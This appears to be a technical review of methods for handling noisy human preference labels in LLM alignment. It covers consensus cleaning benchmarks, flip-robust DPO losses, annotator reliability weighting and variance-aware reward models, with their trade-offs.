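In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. They cleaned four datasets, trained Llama3-8B with DPO on each version, and had a separate reward model score the answers. One method flagged a label if GPT-4o scored the rejected answer higher than the chosen one. Others flagged a label if more than half, or all, of six public reward models scored the rejected answer higher.

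| Average reward after training | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Majority of six: remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority of six: reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| All six: remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| All six: reverse | 6.84 | 4.02 | 3.20 | 5.37 |
| GPT-4o: remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
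| GPT-4o: reverse | 5.77 | 3.99 | 5.75 | 5.30 |

Only one of the 13 methods, removing the labels that a majority rejected, raised the average reward on all four datasets. Reversing those labels instead lowered the average reward on three of the datasets.

To find out why, Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2 and 50 that the vote had kept. Many of the flagged pairs had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request to describe products without any product data. Both answers to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so a model learns nothing useful from either ranking. Some flagged labels were correct, and reversing them introduced errors.

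The very low score for reversal on PKU-SafeRLHF calls for some caution. Removing only the labels that all six models rejected scored only 3.27 there, even though the majority vote removes all of those labels and more. That method reverses no labels, so something other than reversal may have lowered both scores. The GPT-4o rows are more reliable evidence because removal beat reversal on every dataset, with no such anomaly.

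Yeh and Li also argue that a committee did better than a single judge because it is more likely to remove pairs in which both answers are harmful. A single judge keeps such a pair about half the time, they say, whereas a committee gives mixed votes. But their rule implies the opposite, because if six models vote at random, at least four reject the label only 34% of the time, compared with about half the time for a single judge. The committee's advantage more likely comes from making fewer mistakes on pairs in which one answer is better.

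Majority removal also raised the reward in 26 of 28 tests with other training algorithms. With four other base models, it helped in every test on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only three of eight tests on the other two datasets.

A weakness of the benchmark is that reward models did both the cleaning and the judging. The six voting models came from the top of a public leaderboard, RewardBench, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the leaderboard's top 20 models share a base model or very similar training data. Data cleaned to suit one such model will probably also suit another. GPT-4o provided a partly independent check on 200 prompts per dataset, and the model trained on majority-cleaned data won or tied 65 to 77% of the time. Because ties count as successes, a model no better than the original could score above 50%.

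### Human checks at scale

For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, researchers gathered 40 million public pairs and cleaned them in two stages. In the first, people checked a small set of labels, and the researchers identified where a reward model trained on related data still disagreed with them. AI judges then relabelled similar pairs, with human-checked examples in their prompts. The researchers ran this cycle eight times. The second stage was automated. One filter kept a pair only if its label agreed both with a reward model trained only on human-checked labels and with either the AI judges or the main reward model.

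About 26 million pairs remained. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters.

A smaller experiment on the first round compared the filtering methods. Filtering by AI judges alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the AI judges human-labelled examples raised the score 0.9 points above the result with AI judges alone.

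The human advantage depended on how the annotators worked. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, they improved the reward model by 0.4 points, so their quick judgments were hardly better than an AI filter. The gain was 1.1 points when they also had notes on what a good answer to each prompt needed, and 3.2 when they also used search engines and AI assistants and followed a strict protocol. The same annotators labelled a different set of pairs under each condition, which by itself could shift scores by up to 0.6 points.

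Here, the researchers swapped the winner and loser in discarded pairs and added them to the training data, which raised the average from 85.8 to 88.6. This probably worked because their flags rested on human-checked labels and so were right more often than those in PrefCleanBench. The two projects also trained different kinds of models, one reward models and the other chat models.

How well a method corrects labels also depends on how obvious the errors are. In simulations for *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), a method that can reverse labels corrected 27% of the flipped labels when the flips were hard to spot and 85% when they were clear-cut. However, the estimated reward was no more accurate than with a setting less suited to correcting labels. Reversing a wrong label may add little once that label has almost no influence.

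### Changing the loss

Let *L*(*w*, *l*) be the DPO loss on a recorded label, and *L*(*l*, *w*) the loss if the winner and loser trade places. The simplest change mixes the two according to ε, the assumed flip rate. Deng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Reward Modeling for Efficient Safety Alignment of Large Language Model*, give this flip-weighted loss, which they credit to a 2023 note by Mitchell:

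$$L_{\text{weighted}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) + \varepsilon\,L(l,w)$$

For a single label, the flip-weighted loss is lowest when the model gives the recorded winner a probability of 1−ε, where ε is the assumed flip rate. If ε is 0.1, training widens the reward gap until it reaches 2.2 and narrows it if it goes higher. This keeps the model from becoming certain because of one label, but it doesn't correct for the flipped labels. Suppose careful annotators prefer A 90% of the time and a quarter of labels flip, so that 70% of the recorded labels favour A. Plain DPO fits that 70%, while the flip-weighted loss with ε at 0.25 fits 60%, which is further from the careful annotators' 90%.

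An unbiased version subtracts the reverse loss instead of adding it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states it as

$$L_{\text{unbiased}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,L(w,l) - \varepsilon\,L(l,w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When ε is 0.25, a recorded label gets a weight of 1.5 and its reverse gets −0.5. Three in four labels are right, so the true order gets an average weight of 0.75 × 1.5 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 1, and the false order gets 0.25 × 1.5 − 0.75 × 0.5 = 0. On average, training proceeds as if every label were right, and the fitted preference returns to 90%.

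The correction only works if the assumed flip rate, ε, is right. If the real rate is 10% but the developer assumes 25%, the recorded preference for A is 82%, and the correction turns it into 114%. No probability can be that high, so training keeps widening the gap between the two options. An estimate that is too low only leaves part of the shrinkage in place. Developers have little guidance on what rate to assume. The *Guide* suggests that 5 to 20% covers most real data, while Wang and colleagues cite 20 to 40%.

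Wang and colleagues' own loss, UDPO, puts the flip formula inside the logarithm. If Δ is the reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, the loss is, up to a constant,

$$-\log\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

Plain DPO gives the most weight to pairs whose label contradicts the model's ranking. UDPO treats a strong contradiction as a probable label flip. With ε at 0.2, a pair that the model ranks opposite to its label by five points gets about a fiftieth of the weight it gets under DPO.

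Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with each of these losses and compared how often the trained model beat the one it started from. They also tested IPO, a general-purpose alternative to DPO that aims for a fixed reward gap and has no term for flips.

| Win rate | Dialogue, no added flips | Dialogue, 40% flips | Summaries, no added flips | Summaries, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 85.4% | 69.8% | 72.2% | 56.1% |
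| Flip-weighted | 85.3% | 70.9% | 69.6% | 57.0% |
| Unbiased | 88.0% | 84.4% | 85.9% | 77.3% |
| UDPO | 90.8% | 85.6% | 86.3% | 77.2% |
| IPO | 85.6% | 80.0% | 86.5% | 69.3% |

As expected from the arithmetic, the flip-weighted loss did about as well as plain DPO. The added flips hurt the unbiased loss and UDPO far less. Some of their advantage must have another source, because IPO matched them on summaries before anyone added flips. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models instead, the unbiased loss did not really improve on ordinary training, while their own version gained about four points with the same Llama model.

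In PrefCleanBench, however, Yeh and Li found that the unbiased loss trained on uncleaned data produced a lower average reward than plain DPO on all four datasets. Wang and colleagues searched for the best settings for every method, whereas Yeh and Li list one set of training settings for all of them, so a badly chosen ε may explain why their results differ. A developer with no clean data to tune on would also risk choosing ε badly.

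### When the chance of an error depends on the pair

Correcting all labels with a single error rate ε can make a systematic error worse. In the example of annotators misled by a confident tone, 5% of all labels are wrong, but only 10 of the 60 pairs that matter are labeled correctly (17%). Correcting those pairs with an ε of 0.05 lowers the fitted preference for the right answer from 17% to 13%, because the correction assumes that the majority was right and that random mistakes made that majority smaller.

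Wang and colleagues argue that UDPO can handle varying error rates if ε is at least as high as the rate on the worst pair. Their proof requires that rate to be below 50%, and here it is 83%.

Xu and colleagues use a separate flip rate for each pair, but these rates can't be estimated from the comparisons alone. A recorded preference of 70% could be a 90% preference with 25% of labels flipped, or a 70% preference with none flipped. Their method therefore depends on the assumption that features such as length predict mistakes.

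Deng and colleagues estimate a confidence for each pair from the language model's internal activity and use it in the flip-weighted loss. For Llama2-7B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 25.7% with plain DPO to 21.4%. But they also trained on new answers generated by the model, and plain DPO on such data reached 22.8%, so the confidence weights account for only about a third of the gain.

Another approach is to leave out labels that conflict with those of similar answers. Pan and colleagues do this with optimal transport, which matches two sets of points so that the total difference between matched points is as small as possible. Here, the difference between a label and a prediction is small if the texts are similar and the scores agree. The method matches only a set share of the data and leaves out the labels that differ most from the predictions.

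Pan and colleagues tested their method on labels with simulated flips that depended on the content. On HelpSteer, ordinary training explained 9% of the variation in the true labels, a standard correction for known error rates explained 12%, and their method explained 31%. The best share of the data to keep was about one minus the noise rate, so the developer still has to estimate that rate. They acknowledge that the method may fail when errors follow a consistent pattern, as in the confident-tone example.

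*Learning Where It Matters* proposes a method that doesn't require an error rate. It gives less weight to pairs whose ranking would reverse after a small change to the model. In the paper's tests, models trained this way ranked new pairs more accurately than models trained with losses designed for noise, both when labels were flipped at random and when they were flipped based on length.

### Weighting annotators by reliability

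If several people judged each pair, a developer can estimate who is reliable. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use a procedure from 1979:

1. Guess the right answer to each comparison.
2. For each annotator, estimate how often she says A, B or "tie" when the right answer is each of these.
3. Work out the right answers again, giving more weight to the annotators who seem accurate.
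4. Repeat the last two steps until the estimates settle.

One annotator who is right 90% of the time can then outvote two who are right 60% of the time. If she says A and they say B, the chance that A is right is 80%, assuming their errors are independent and A and B were equally likely beforehand.

Huang and colleagues drop pairs that end in a tie and weight each remaining pair in DPO by how much the reliable annotators agree. With the MultiPref dataset, this raised Llama-3-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a test that adjusts for response length, from 35.6% to 38.3%. On a second test, Arena-Hard, Llama gained 2.9 points but a Qwen model lost 1.1.

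The gains may not have come from knowing which annotators were reliable. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so Huang and colleagues used each judgment's position in the list as a stand-in for a person. The gain on AlpacaEval 2 was still about 3 points, as on the other dataset. On both datasets, the procedure also raised the share of ties from 12% to about 30%, and dropping so many contested pairs may explain much of the gains.

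The procedure estimates the correct answers from the annotators' responses and measures each annotator's reliability by agreement with those estimates. If one annotator checks facts while five others trust a confident tone, the procedure will rate the one who checks facts as unreliable and give their answers less weight.

### Rewards with a variance

A reward model can represent disagreement between people instead of treating one side as right. The distributional models of Zhang and colleagues do this by giving each answer a mean and a variance. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparisons can't determine both, because doubling every mean and standard deviation leaves the model's predictions unchanged. For example, the better of two answers wins 76% of the time whether their means are one point apart with standard deviations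 of 1 or two points apart with standard deviations of 2.

Their remedy adds two coarse judgments of whether each answer clears a low bar and whether it clears a high one. If the bars are at 0 and 2, an answer that clears the low bar 84% of the time has a mean one standard deviation above 0. If it also clears the high bar half of the time, its mean is 2, so its standard deviation must also be 2.

A 3-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref with these extra labels scored 80.4% on RewardBench. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model scored 71.7%, and a mean-and-variance model without the extra labels scored 73.2%. The extra labels came from an AI judge, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so the model trained on them may simply have learned the judge's opinions. On a test of human preferences, it scored 58.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 59.3%.

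Fang and colleagues also used the variance to choose among answers, ranking them by a low percentile of their predicted reward. An answer with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 2 has a tenth percentile of about −0.6. One with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 has a tenth percentile of about 0.4, so it ranks higher despite its lower mean. Lower percentiles led to better scores from the gold reward model. Like the penalties for disagreement in reward model ensembles, this method guards against overrated answers, but it also favours answers that nobody dislikes over answers that some people love.

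### Minority views, hard cases and the judges' own biases

Cleaning by consensus may delete good labels along with bad ones. Suppose 80% of the labels on some kind of pair favour answer A. Perhaps everyone prefers A and a fifth of the labels are slips, or perhaps a fifth of people really prefer B. The data look the same, so each treatment has the same effect in both cases:

| Treatment | Fitted preference for A |
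|---|---|
| Plain training | 80% |
| Remove or reverse the labels for B | 100% |
| Flip-weighted loss, ε = 0.2 | 68% |
| Unbiased loss or UDPO, ε = 0.2 | 100% |

If the labels for B are mistakes, 100% is the right result. But if they reflect a minority's taste, every remedy in the table except the flip-weighted loss erases it. UDPO also erases it at any higher ε. Wang and colleagues present this tolerance of overestimates of ε as an advantage, which it is if, as they assume, every pair has a single right answer.

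Nobody has measured how often automatic cleaning removes minority viewpoints in practice. Yeh and Li warn that it may, and note that without known right answers they can't count how many good labels each method removed. A higher average reward after cleaning doesn't show that the removed labels were bad, because a reward model that reflects the majority's preferences will score the loss of a minority view as an improvement.

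*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) does the reverse of consensus cleaning. To train a reward model for a minority group, it keeps only the pairs on which a general reward model disagrees with the group's labels, which leaves a half to a third of the data. But this also keeps slips, because they differ from the general model's predictions too. Suppose the group differs from the majority on 20 pairs in 100, and 10% of its labels are slips. The filter then keeps 18 real differences and 8 slips, which raises the noise rate from 10% to 31%.

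The AI judges can also add their own biases to the data. Reward models favour jargon more than people do, so a committee of them could vote against annotators who preferred the plainer answer. But this can be avoided. The 8-billion-parameter *Skywork-Reward-V2* model scored 86.5% on the hardest part of a test of whether style sways reward models, compared with 54.0% for the best earlier open model. Human checks with search engines and other tools probably helped, because they gave the AI judges information to use besides their own biases.

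Hard cases raise a similar problem, since models disagree most about the prompts they can learn most from. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps only the prompts on which four models disagree, then writes specific criteria for each one and generates new answers to compare. It uses disagreement to decide where to collect better labels rather than which labels to delete. *Skywork-Reward-V2* uses its reward model's errors in much the same way. It fetches up to eight similar pairs for relabelling for each human-checked pair that the model gets wrong, but only one for a pair that the model gets right with 90% confidence.
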